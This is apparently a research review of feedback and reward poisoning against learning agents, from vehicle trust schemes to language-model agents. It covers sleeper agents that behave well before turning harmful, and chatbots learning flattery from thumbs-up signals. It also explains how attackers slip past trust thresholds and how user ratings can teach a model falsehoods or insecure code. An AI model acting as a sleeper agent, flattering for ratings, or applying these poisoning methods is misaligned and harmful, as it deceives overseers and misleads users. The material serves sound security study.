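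New arrivals are also a problem, because a vehicle may pass a roadside station only once and have no record there. *CARES* (2022) adjusts the trust levels of incoming vehicles using Q-learning and transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from one task in another. It considers malicious vehicles that report false traffic conditions to clear the road for themselves or to send others somewhere dangerous. In simulations, it detected these vehicles more accurately than existing schemes did. These false reports target other drivers, whereas an attack on the learner would start with accurate reports to make it trust new arrivals more.

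### Choosing a route through trusted vehicles

In the system by Sarker and colleagues, trust determines which actions an agent may take. Vehicles relay a packet to its destination, and each vehicle must choose the next one. It first excludes neighbours whose trust score is below a threshold, then uses Q-learning to choose among the rest, preferring those that should stay within radio range longest.

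The trust score combines the vehicle's own observations with reports from its neighbours:

trust = ρ × own observation + (1 − ρ) × reports

The factor ρ is supposed to express confidence in the vehicle's own observations. For α forwarded and β dropped packets, the published formula is

ρ = 12αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

ρ is 1 after one forwarded packet and one dropped, and 0.004 after 50 forwarded and one dropped. The formula measures uncertainty, so as printed it gives more weight to other vehicles' reports the more a vehicle has seen for itself, which would make false accusations more effective. In the simulations, however, an honest vehicle kept a high trust score despite false accusations, so the program may have used the opposite weighting.

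The published algorithm also discounts old evidence in an unusual way. It reduces the count of forwarded packets over time and appears to add the difference to the count of dropped packets. Direct trust therefore falls slowly even for a vehicle that forwards every packet, as one of the simulations confirms.

The attackers either dropped every packet or carried out an on-off attack, dropping some packets and forwarding the rest. In a network of 64 vehicles, a single attacker became part of a route up to 70 per cent less often than a normal vehicle. When a fifth of the vehicles were on-off attackers, the network lost up to 57 per cent fewer packets than with an earlier secure routing method that also uses reinforcement learning. In a comparison without attackers, the system responded up to 54 per cent faster than another learning method.

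All of these attackers followed a fixed pattern and didn't respond to the learned routes. They could probably have influenced the reward, which is the predicted time two vehicles will stay in contact. The prediction uses the position, speed and direction that each vehicle broadcasts about itself. If an attacker has 100 metres left before it leaves radio range and is 10 metres per second faster than the sender, contact will last 10 seconds. If it claims to be only 1 metre per second faster, the prediction rises to 100 seconds.

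An attacker could also falsify Q-values, because a vehicle updates its own estimate using the highest Q-value of the neighbour it is considering. Sarker and colleagues warn that attackers in earlier routing schemes can share false Q-values to attract traffic, but their own update also needs a value from the neighbour. The trust threshold limits attacks that use false speeds or Q-values, because a vehicle that drops most packets isn't eligible as the next stop. However, an on-off attacker could forward enough packets to remain eligible, attract extra traffic with false speeds or Q-values, and then drop selected packets. The simulations tested on-off behaviour but not this combination.

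### Learning from a detector that may be poisoned

Trust can also determine whose experience an agent learns from. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2024) studies roadside stations that use deep reinforcement learning to recognise false messages from vehicles. A station can learn faster from other stations' experience, but an attacker may have poisoned some of those stations.

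The learning station therefore tests each source by running its policy on the station's own traffic for a limited number of training episodes and adding up the rewards. It then rescales the totals so that the best source has a trust value of 1 and the worst has 0, and accepts only sources above a threshold. More trusted sources contribute more experience.

The experiment used simulated vehicle messages from a public dataset, with two honest sources and one poisoned source. In one attack, an insider relabelled the messages of 5 per cent of the misbehaving vehicles as genuine. In the other, an outsider altered what the source's agent observed during training to push the agent towards a harmful policy. The outsider knew the reward function but not the details of the neural network.

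The baseline was a station that learned from scratch for 250 episodes. In the tests on false positions and flooding attacks, a station that had help from others matched the baseline's best result after 17 to 62 per cent fewer episodes. A trust threshold of 0.8 excluded the poisoned source, but a threshold of 0.5 let it in.

If the experiment followed the published formula, the worst of the three sources must have received a trust score of 0, so a poisoned source that reached 0.5 must have done better in the test than one of the honest sources. The formula also scores the sources only relative to each other, so if an attacker had poisoned all three, the best of them would still have received full trust.

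Sedar and colleagues compare the two thresholds most closely in the false-position tests, where the learner did about equally well with either one. They credit two further safeguards: less trusted sources contribute less, and a filter discards unhelpful experiences. The similar results could also mean that the poisoned source did little harm. The comparison with learning from scratch shows the benefit of shared experience but doesn't isolate the benefit of measuring trust.

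The attackers corrupted a source's training without trying to pass the learner's test. An attacker who knew about the test could build a detector that works well on ordinary traffic but ignores one rare kind of misbehaviour. The test would be least likely to reveal this gap when the learner most needs help, because the learner's own traffic doesn't yet contain the attack it needs to learn about. The trust value also depends on rewards from correctly labelled messages. The dataset supplies those labels, but a real station would have to get them elsewhere, and an attacker who could falsify them could raise a poisoned source's score.

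### Software agents that change their behaviour

Software agents based on large language models increasingly work in groups, passing instructions and results to each other. A sleeper agent in such a group works normally and gains trust, then becomes harmful only when a particular trigger appears. This resembles an on-off attack, except that the trigger, rather than the trust score, determines when the harmful phase begins.

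*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that updates trust without reinforcement learning. A small language model first screens every instruction one agent sends another. If an instruction looks doubtful, a jury of agents with relevant expertise votes on it, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The outcome updates the sender's Beta reputation. Unsafe instructions weigh much more than safe ones, and both weigh more in critical tasks. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, DynaTrust disconnects it and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory.

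The researchers tested the system on programming tasks mixed with attacks in a ratio of five to one, using four agent frameworks and five language models.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each exchange separately, blocked an average of 48.7 per cent of attacks. DynaTrust blocked between 85.4 and 99.0 per cent across the 20 combinations. Without the trust history, it still blocked between 75 and 88 per cent, so the screening and the jury account for most of the protection.

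DynaTrust has an advantage over immediate isolation because it tolerates occasional mistakes, but this also gives a sleeper agent more time. In a test of 100 exchanges that included 20 attacks, trust in the sleeper dropped after an attack at exchange 7 and again at exchange 34, and partly recovered each time. DynaTrust disconnected it only at exchange 69. The jury could still block individual instructions before then, so some of the earlier attacks may have failed. Li and colleagues say that the penalty for unsafe behaviour is far greater than the reward for safe behaviour, but they don't publish its size, so readers can't calculate how often an attacker could strike.

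The attacks followed triggers and didn't adjust to the trust score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of malicious experts could bypass the checks by supporting each other. The same group could presumably also falsely accuse an honest agent by voting against its instructions until DynaTrust disconnected it. Replacing an agent with one that has a fresh memory removes harmful instructions stored in the old memory, but if the trigger lies in the underlying language model, the replacement would inherit it and start with full trust.

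### When a long record protects the attacker

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, addresses a related problem in a shared memory where software agents store facts for later use. A false entry can influence every agent that reads it, even in later sessions. The system gives each agent a trust score of 1.0 at the start and blocks it from writing or deleting once the score falls below 0.3. Each signal about an agent's behaviour changes the score as follows:

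new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01 × n)

Here n is the number of earlier signals about the agent, and δ is the size of the new one. δ is −0.03 for flagged content and +0.01 for a consistent write. The divisor grows with n, so the score of an agent with a long record changes more slowly.

It also resists justified change. The first flagged act lowers a new agent's trust by 0.03, but lowers the trust of an agent with 1,000 earlier signals by less than 0.003. The table shows how many consecutive flagged acts it takes to lower trust from 1.0 to just below 0.3.

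| Earlier signals | Loss from the first flagged act | Flagged acts before the system blocks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | about 27 |
| 100 | 0.015 | about 53 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | about 290 |

The calculation assumes that the earlier signals left trust at 1.0, for instance because the program caps it there. The published formula has no cap, and without one, 1,000 consistent writes would raise trust to 3.4, enough for the agent to commit almost 2,000 flagged acts. An attacker could also mix good and bad behaviour, since three consistent writes roughly cancel one flagged act.

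In Kloft and Laskov's analysis of gradual drift, the old samples come from the legitimate user, so long memory makes a profile harder for an attacker to move. Here the attacker supplies the long record, and the same resistance to change protects the attacker. Forgetting would remove that advantage, but scores would also recover faster after an attack.

Bhardwaj's reported tests use a different rule, so they don't measure this weakness. They compute trust as the mean of a Beta distribution, starting at 0.67. In one test, a sleeper agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for another 100. Its trust score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, low enough for the system to block it. The results don't include the number of false entries the agent had written by the time its score fell below 0.3.

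Blocking an agent doesn't remove what it has already written. SuperLocalMemory stores every entry with the writer's identity and trust score at the time of writing, so false entries from a former sleeper agent may carry a high score. The identity is more useful for cleaning up because it lets an operator find everything the agent wrote, including entries from when it was trusted.

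## How does false feedback change what an agent learns?

An attacker who falsifies an agent's rewards can teach it to prefer a bad action, as in the café example from the first section. Researchers studying reward poisoning try to determine how many rewards the attacker has to change, and by how much. Most of this work consists of proofs and small simulations, and none of the learners below was an authenticator.

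Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. "Ask for proof" earns an average reward of 0.6, and "let pass" earns 0.4. An attacker lowers the reward by 0.3 every time the agent asks for proof. Asking for proof now appears to earn 0.3, so the agent learns to prefer letting people pass. If the agent asks for proof 40 times in 10,000 rounds, the attacker removes a total of 40 × 0.3 = 12 units of reward. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the attacker must turn about 12 of the 24 expected successes into failures.

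The attacker could also raise the reward for "let pass" by 0.3, which would give it an apparent average of 0.7. But the attacker would then have to alter the reward in each of the 9,960 rounds in which the agent chose that action, for a total change of 2,988 units. Poisoning requires less total change when it lowers the reward for an action that the agent will soon stop choosing.

### Why an agent that explores little is cheap to mislead

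Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A good bandit algorithm is a no-regret learner, meaning its average loss against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. To achieve this, it has to try actions that look inferior less and less often. An attacker makes the good action look inferior and has to falsify feedback only when the agent tries it. The better the algorithm is at avoiding actions that look inferior, the less feedback the attacker has to falsify.

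In the example above, the attacker knew both averages. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. The attacker sees each action and its true reward, and keeps a running average for every action. Whenever the agent picks an action other than the attacker's favourite, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's average below the favourite's by a safety margin. The margin shrinks as the attacker collects more evidence about the favourite.

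Jun and colleagues proved that this attack succeeds against two popular algorithms, and that the total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the total is proportional to the logarithm, an attack over 100 million rounds requires twice as much change as one over 10,000. The first algorithm, ε-greedy, usually picks the action with the highest average reward and sometimes picks one at random. In a simulation with two actions and a 1/t probability of a random choice in round t, the agent chose the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it.

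The second algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each action's average and picks the highest total:

total = average reward + 3σ × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the round, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus leads the agent back to actions it has rarely tried. In a simulation of ten million rounds, the attack made the agent choose the worse action in all but two rounds. Without the attack, the agent chose it in 156 rounds.

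This result requires very large false rewards. If the good action has been tried twice by round ten million, its bonus is about 8.5σ, so its average reward must be at least that far below the other action's. Jun and colleagues don't limit the size of the attacker's changes, and they note that bounded rewards need a new analysis. An authenticator whose rewards are always 0 or 1 can't receive a reward far below 0.

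The formula still gives an estimate for that case. The table uses the earlier example, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, and sets σ to 0.5, a standard value for rewards between 0 and 1. It does not account for luck in the early rounds.

| Agent | Attack on "ask for proof" | Times the agent tries it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice in 10% of rounds | reward lowered by 0.3 | 500 | 150 |
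| UCB | reward lowered by 0.3 | about 950 | about 285 |
| UCB | every reward set to 0 | about 104 | about 62 |

Against UCB, falsifying each reward by a larger amount requires less manipulation in total. Lowering the reward by 0.3 leaves the two actions close together, so the agent keeps comparing them. If every reward is 0, it stops comparing them sooner. Even with bounded rewards, the agent lets people pass in about 99 per cent of rounds.

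More exploration makes an attack harder, but an authenticator can't explore freely. An agent that chooses at random in 10 per cent of rounds lets people pass without proof in 5 per cent of all rounds, even if it has learned the right policy and nobody is attacking.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later showed that an attacker can manipulate UCB with a total change to the rewards on the order of the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Jun and colleagues had reached that rate only for an attacker who knows the number of rounds in advance. The 2020 paper also proved the first lower bound on the total change required, which showed that its attack was close to optimal.

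### A limit on each false reward

An authenticator's decisions affect the situations that follow, unlike actions in a bandit problem. For example, requesting a password now changes how confident the system is an hour later. A false reward in one state can therefore affect decisions in other states.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied this case for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker can change each reward by at most Δ and wants the agent to adopt a particular policy in certain states. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the environment and reads the agent's Q-values at every step. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the attack by counting the steps at which those Q-values don't yet produce the desired policy, so this measure isn't comparable with the units above.

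If an attacker adds Δ to every reward, a Q-value rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on, which adds up to Δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is ten times Δ. Zhang and colleagues proved that no sequence of false rewards can keep a Q-value further than this from its true value in the long run. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can at most raise one and lower the other by that amount. An attack therefore fails if

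Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

The limit's guarantee depends on which gap between true Q-values is used. A limit based on the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state guarantees that the agent eventually learns the correct policy everywhere. A limit based on the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse guarantees only that the attacker can't impose the desired policy, so the agent may still learn a wrong one.

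There is also a level above which an attack can succeed:

Δ > (1 + γ) × largest gap to reverse / 2

Suppose an attacker wants to change one decision with a gap of 0.4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attack is impossible if each change to the feedback is limited to less than 0.02, and possible if the limit is above 0.38. Between these values, the theorems don't establish whether the attack is possible. With γ at 0.5, the two values are 0.10 and 0.30, so an agent that gives less weight to the future has a larger guaranteed safe range.

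The safety guarantees assume that the learning rate shrinks towards zero in a particular way as the agent gains experience. An authenticator that has to follow its owner's changing habits would probably keep its learning rate above some minimum, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Attackers who watch the agent learn

A non-adaptive attacker decides in advance how to falsify the reward for each action in each state. The agent then has to discover the false rewards by itself, which can take a very long time in states it rarely visits. Suppose an agent moves along a line and prefers to go left, but takes a random step 10 per cent of the time, so it steps right with a probability of 5 per cent. The probability of three steps right in a row is 1 in 8,000, and the probability of five is about 1 in 3.2 million.

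An adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lead an agent to the states where the attacker wants to change its behavior. At each step, the attacker reads the agent's Q-values and calculates the false reward that would give the desired action the highest value by a small margin. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that first guides the agent to the most distant state that matters and changes the agent's preferred action there, then moves on to nearer states without undoing the earlier changes.

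In the café example, a reported theft would lower the Q-value of "let pass" to 0.18, while "ask for proof" stays at 0.50. An attacker who wants "let pass" to reach 0.51 instead has to raise the reward by 1.65, from −1 to 0.65. This increase is the difference between the two Q-values for "let pass" divided by the learning rate of 0.2, or (0.51 − 0.18) / 0.2. If the limit on each change were 1, the attacker could raise the reward only to 0, and the Q-value would still fall from 0.40 to 0.38. The attacker would then have to falsify other rewards, such as those for "ask for proof".

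Zhang and colleagues proved that, in grid-like environments, the number of steps the adaptive attack needs is at most polynomial in the number of states, provided that Δ is large enough and the attacker targets few states. Part of this bound grows exponentially with the number of targeted states. With two actions and 10 per cent exploration, each additional target multiplies that part by 20. The attack is therefore better suited to gaining access in one or two contexts than to rewriting the whole policy.

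Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the time their non-adaptive attack needs, and that bound is exponential in the number of states. An upper bound doesn't rule out a faster non-adaptive attack, so the claim that such attacks need exponential time rests partly on experiments. The researchers used reinforcement learning to search for the best attacks on lines of 3 to 12 states, with a limit of 2 on each change. The time needed grew roughly exponentially with the length of the line for the best non-adaptive attack, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks, which is slower growth than the proven bound.

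They tested several limits in an environment with five states in a line. Every move gave a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and the attacker wanted the agent to keep walking into the wall at the far end. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 100,000, at which the agent had not yet learned the attacker's policy.

| Attack | Limit on each change | Steps |
|---|---|---|
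| Non-adaptive, from the proof | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, from the proof | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, improved by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The first two rows exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacker was also allowed changes to the rewards five times as large. However, non-adaptive attacks improved little when the limit rose to 1. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones, so watching the agent learn helps only an attacker who can also change the rewards substantially.

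Attacks also succeeded at 0.1, even though the theorem guarantees success only above 0.132. The guaranteed safe range on this line ends at 0.0069, so the true boundary lies between 0.0069 and 0.1.

The agent in these experiments had a constant learning rate of 0.9, compared with 0.2 in the café example, so each false reward had an unusually large effect. An attacker would need deep access to the device or server to read an authenticator's Q-values at every step, and might then find it easier to change the policy directly.

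### False costs that stay the same

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Yunhan Huang and Quanyan Zhu (2019) studied an agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and an attacker who always gives it the same false cost for the same action in the same state. They call this attack stealthy because its consistency makes it hard to detect. They proved that Q-learning still settles on stable values if the false costs are bounded. The agent then behaves as if it has finished learning, but it has learned to minimise the false costs instead of the true ones.

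The false costs can shift the final Q-values by at most 1 / (1 − γ) times the largest falsification. Huang and Zhu used this bound to derive a "robust region" around the true costs. If the false costs stay inside it, the agent never learns the attacker's chosen policy. The region's radius has the same formula as Zhang and colleagues' limit for a particular target policy, and under either limit the agent could still learn a third policy. Only the limit based on the smallest gap rules out any change in the learned policy.

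In one example, an agent controls a reservoir with three water levels by opening or shutting a valve that feeds a turbine. It should open the valve when the water is highest, but the attacker wants it shut at that level so that the reservoir overflows. With a discount factor of 0.8, the true Q-values at the highest level are 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it, a gap of 35.32. The radius is 0.2 × 35.32 / 2 = 3.532, so an attacker who can change each cost by at most 3.5 can't make the agent learn to shut the valve at that level.

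A change slightly above 3.532 wouldn't necessarily work either. Huang and Zhu also give exact conditions for a successful attack. In the reservoir example, these require the attacker to change several costs by about 17.7 each, five times the radius. An attacker who could falsify only the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level would have to turn a cost of 30 into a gain of more than 5.3. A designer who knew only the radius would greatly underestimate how well this system resists the attack.

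An attacker can sometimes change what an agent does in one state by falsifying feedback from another. In the reservoir example, false costs at the middle level could make the agent open the valve at the lowest level, where it should save water. In another case, an attacker who could falsify costs only at the highest level could impose a chosen policy at all three levels, whatever the true costs were at the other two. This result assumes no limit on the size of the false costs. For an authenticator, it suggests that protecting the feedback received in sensitive contexts isn't enough if an attacker can freely falsify feedback in the contexts that lead to or from them.

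### Attacking without knowing the learner

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can begin without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm. The paper's attack, U2, targets many agents that learn the same task one after another, such as personal assistants on different phones. The attack requires each agent to be a no-regret learner and every state to remain reachable under any policy.

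The U2 attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip. This makes all actions equally good, so an agent has to try each one many times before it can be confident that none is better. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and the effects of each action. In the second phase, the attacker lowers the rewards of unwanted actions enough to make the desired policy best in every environment that fits the records. In this phase, the attacker changes rewards only when an agent deviates from that policy.

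Rakhsha and colleagues define the cost of an attack as the average change per reward, plus a penalty whenever an agent doesn't follow the policy the attacker wants. They prove an upper bound on this cost that has two parts. The first part comes from the attack's first phase and shrinks as the number of agents grows, because only the first agents receive random rewards. The second part shrinks as each agent learns for longer. In the long run, the average cost approaches zero, as it does for a white-box attacker.

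Reaching the long run may take a very large number of observations, however. One example is a small authenticator with ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, in a population of 1,000 agents. To keep the attacker's cost per deviation no more than 0.1 above the white-box cost, with a few per cent chance that the guarantee fails, their bound requires about 18 billion observations of every action in every state. Such bounds usually overstate what an attack needs, but the main paper has no experiment that would give a more realistic number.

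The attack is black-box only in the sense that the attacker's knowledge is limited. The attacker still sees every state, action and true reward, and can replace any reward before the agent receives it. Rakhsha and colleagues mention a dishonest seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead a shop's ranking system. Such a seller would have similarly limited knowledge, but could only add to honest customers' feedback, not replace it.

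### Who could change the rewards of an access system?

An attacker inside the data pipeline most closely fits the assumptions of these proofs. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems often choose actions, collect rewards and update the policy on separate machines. Someone could alter a reward when the system matches it with the earlier action, or when it sends the pair to the machine that updates the policy. In a company's login system, the attacker might be an administrator of the logging service or an intruder who has compromised it.

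RLAuth offers less opportunity for false feedback, because a person without access to the app's data could influence its rewards only through the context counts. Xiao and colleagues' authenticator for car networks is more exposed because it relies on outside reports of false acceptances.

Users could also supply false feedback through ordinary channels. If a login system learns from answers to the question "Was this you?", an intruder who controls the account can answer yes. A dishonest customer could complain about every password request. These people can falsify only the feedback from their own sessions, so their influence depends on how much of the agent's experience comes from them.

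In the two-action example, suppose one agent learns from all of a company's users, rewards are 0 or 1, and the attackers account for the same share of rounds for both actions. If they report every password request as a failure, they must supply more than a third of the feedback to make "let pass" look better. If they also report every "let pass" as a success, more than a sixth is enough. Few attackers could control a sixth of a large company's logins. An agent that learns separately for each account or phone is much easier to influence, because an intruder may supply most or all of its recent feedback.

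Access through hired raters is also uncertain. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators that inserts false comparisons into the human ratings used for training. The paper acknowledges that the researchers assumed the attacker had access to the raters and could not verify this.

### When ordinary users rate a language model

Language models provide better evidence that outsiders can influence a learner through its feedback. Many companies train these models partly on users' ratings of answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with no more access than any other user, who could write prompts and rate the answers but couldn't write the answers or edit the training data.

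A rating can reinforce only what the model has already produced, so Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker who used prompts that sometimes made the model give a false answer. The attacker then rated the false answers up and the true ones down. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and used them to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. They mainly used KTO, a method that trains a model directly on individual positive and negative ratings. KTO raises the probability of well-rated answers without a cycle of actions and rewards, so the trained model is related to a reinforcement-learning agent but isn't one in the sense used here.

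Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over the true one in 5 per cent of tests. After training on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of which came from the attacker, it did so in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine quality check would probably not have revealed the attack.

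Diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary ones helped less than one might expect. In tests with false financial news, the model preferred the false headline 34 per cent of the time before poisoning, and still 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other topics and do little to cancel that effect. In the shared login agent above, by contrast, honest users rate the same two actions as the attackers and pull the averages back.

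It is easier to manipulate a model's choice between two prepared answers than what it says in free conversation. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples had no effect, even when up to 40 per cent of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. Insecure programming was easier to teach. With the original 2,000 examples, 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open coding tasks contained the security flaw the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to replace a fact.

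The training method also matters. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report a poisoning rate of 11 per cent in the two-choice tests and 5 per cent in open answers. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but 11 per cent is far below the 51 or 65 per cent for KTO.

Attackers may not have to give the ratings themselves. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack on a recommendation system whose users are software agents based on language models. The attacker published posts in five stages, and the agents' own likes led the system from one stage to the next. Posts from the final stage first filled at least half of an agent's ten-post feed after 179 to 248 of 400 rounds, depending on the language model. Because each agent chose what to like, a check for fake accounts or forged ratings would have found nothing wrong with the feedback. The experiment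 doesn't show how human users would react to the same posts.

These experiments didn't attack a commercial service, but unwelcome ratings also occur in practice. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a case from real conversation logs in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. The user's motive is unknown, but training on that praise would have encouraged more such answers.

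Some developers already avoid using ratings as a direct reward, for reasons unrelated to attackers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in production, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained on this signal could learn to flatter. The developers used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. A group of users could still influence those scores with false ratings, but the scores would be only part of the ranking rather than the entire reward.

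## When does false feedback fail, and which learners withstand it?

The two-action attack in the previous section works because the agent keeps a separate average for each action. Many agents instead estimate rewards from features that several actions share, so a false reward for one action also changes the estimates for others. In some of these problems, an attacker can't impose a chosen policy with only a small amount of false feedback, even on an agent with no special defence. In others, the agent needs a learning method designed for corrupted feedback to withstand the attack. The evidence comes from proofs and from experiments on simulated control tasks, small artificial environments and video games, but none of the experiments involved an authenticator.

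### When actions share features

Suppose an authenticator can request a password, let the user pass, or request a fingerprint. The designer describes each action by two numbers, called features, and sets the features of the fingerprint request halfway between those of the other two actions. The agent models the reward as a weighted sum of the features and learns the two weights from experience. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.2.

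| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after an attack in favour of "let pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a password | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Let pass | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ask for a fingerprint | (½, ½) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An attacker who wants the agent always to ask for a fingerprint can't raise that action's estimated reward above both of the others, because it is always their average. If the attacker lowers the password's reward to 0.3 while the fingerprint keeps earning 0.4, the agent's estimate for letting people pass becomes 0.5. The best the attacker can achieve is a tie, with all three actions at 0.4.

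The obstacle disappears if the fingerprint has its own independent feature, so that the three actions become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The attacker can then lower the rewards of the other two actions to 0, which makes the fingerprint the best action by 0.4. An agent that keeps a separate Q-value for each action in each state, as in the café example, can be attacked in the same way.

Even with shared features, the agent is protected against only one target policy. A thief would rather have the agent let people pass, and the last column of the table shows how to cause this without changing the rewards for letting people pass. Lowering the password's reward to 0 also lowers the fingerprint's estimate to 0.1, which makes "let pass" the best action. An attacker who only wants the agent to make more mistakes, under any policy, may also succeed.

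Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found this kind of resistance in one-step problems. In their example, three actions have the features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2) and earn rewards of 1, 3 and 1, and the attacker wants the agent to choose the first. The features of the second and third add up to four times those of the first, so as long as the first action earns 1, the other two must earn 4 between them, and at least one must earn 2 or more. Without the third action, the attack would work, because the attacker could lower the second action's reward to 0.

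An attack on all three actions could still work. If the attacker also lowered the target's own reward to −1, the rewards for the other two could both fall to −2, making the target the best action. But the attacker would have to falsify the target's reward in almost every round.

Wang and colleagues also proved that an attacker can impose any target when every action has an independent feature. Earlier papers on bandits studied only problems of this kind, which is why they always found a successful attack.

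### A test for whole policies

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to problems in which actions also affect later states. They studied linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are both weighted sums of features. The agent plays T episodes of a fixed length, and the attacker wants it to follow a target policy.

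Their test looks for a set of false rewards r† that would make the target policy best. It calculates Q-values Q† from these rewards and solves the following problem:

maximise ε, subject to

Q†(s, target action) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a

r†(s, target action) = r(s, target action)

Both conditions apply in every state that the target policy reaches. A third condition limits the size of the weights behind the false rewards. The optimisation problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

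ε* is the largest possible ε, meaning the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target policy look better than every alternative without changing the rewards that policy earns. In the example above, ε* is 0 for the fingerprint with shared features. If rewards can't fall below 0, ε* is 0.4 for the fingerprint with its own feature and 0.1 for "let pass" with shared features.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that an attacker can impose the target policy at sublinear cost if and only if ε* is positive. Sublinear cost means that the average cost per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

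If ε* is positive, the attacker gives the agent false rewards whenever it departs from the target policy and leaves the rewards alone when it complies. Measured by the rewards the agent sees, each departure adds at least ε* to its regret, so a no-regret learner can depart only rarely. For example, if its total regret after a million episodes is 1,000 and ε* is 0.1, it has departed at most 10,000 times, or in 1 per cent of episodes. With an ε* of 0.01, the limit is 100,000 departures, so the attacker may have to falsify rewards in more episodes when ε* is small.

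The proof for a negative ε* works by contradiction. If an attack succeeded with little change to the rewards, the agent would follow the target policy almost all the time and receive mostly true rewards while doing so, so its estimates for that policy would be accurate. It would also have to rate the target actions at least as highly as the alternatives. Its estimates would then satisfy the conditions of the program with an ε of at least 0, which is impossible when ε*, the largest such ε, is negative.

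A tie, where ε* is exactly 0, needs a separate argument. Wang and colleagues gave one for one-step problems, using a version of UCB. The target's exploration bonus shrinks as the agent keeps choosing that action, so the larger bonuses for the neglected actions break the tie in their favour.

A problem counts as resistant if at least one no-regret learner withstands every attack that makes only small total changes to the rewards. The theorem's proof uses LSVI-UCB, a version of UCB that estimates the weights, so some descriptions overstate the result when they call this resistance independent of the learning algorithm. Other learners may be easier to mislead. In the fingerprint example, an agent that ignored the features and kept three separate averages would still be a no-regret learner, but the attacker could make the fingerprint look best by lowering the other two rewards. The protection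 therefore requires both shared features and an agent that uses them.

The test also covers problems without shared features if the third condition limits the size of each change to a reward instead of the size of each change to the weights. It then reproduces the higher of the two thresholds that Zhang and colleagues found for Q-learning.

### Does the test predict real attacks?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran the test on three simulated control tasks. In Half-Cheetah, a robot is supposed to run forwards, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In Mountain Car, the attacker wanted the car to climb the wrong hill. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the learner to hold the pendulum out sideways instead of upright.

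These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers first used a method called CTRL to learn features that make them approximately linear. The learned features differed from one training run to the next, so the test classified some versions of the same task as vulnerable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and let the attacks run for up to 20,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of versions for which the prediction was right, judged first by whether the attacker's total cost levelled off and then by whether the agent adopted the target policy.

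| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: agent adopted the target | Robust: cost kept growing | Robust: agent didn't adopt the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
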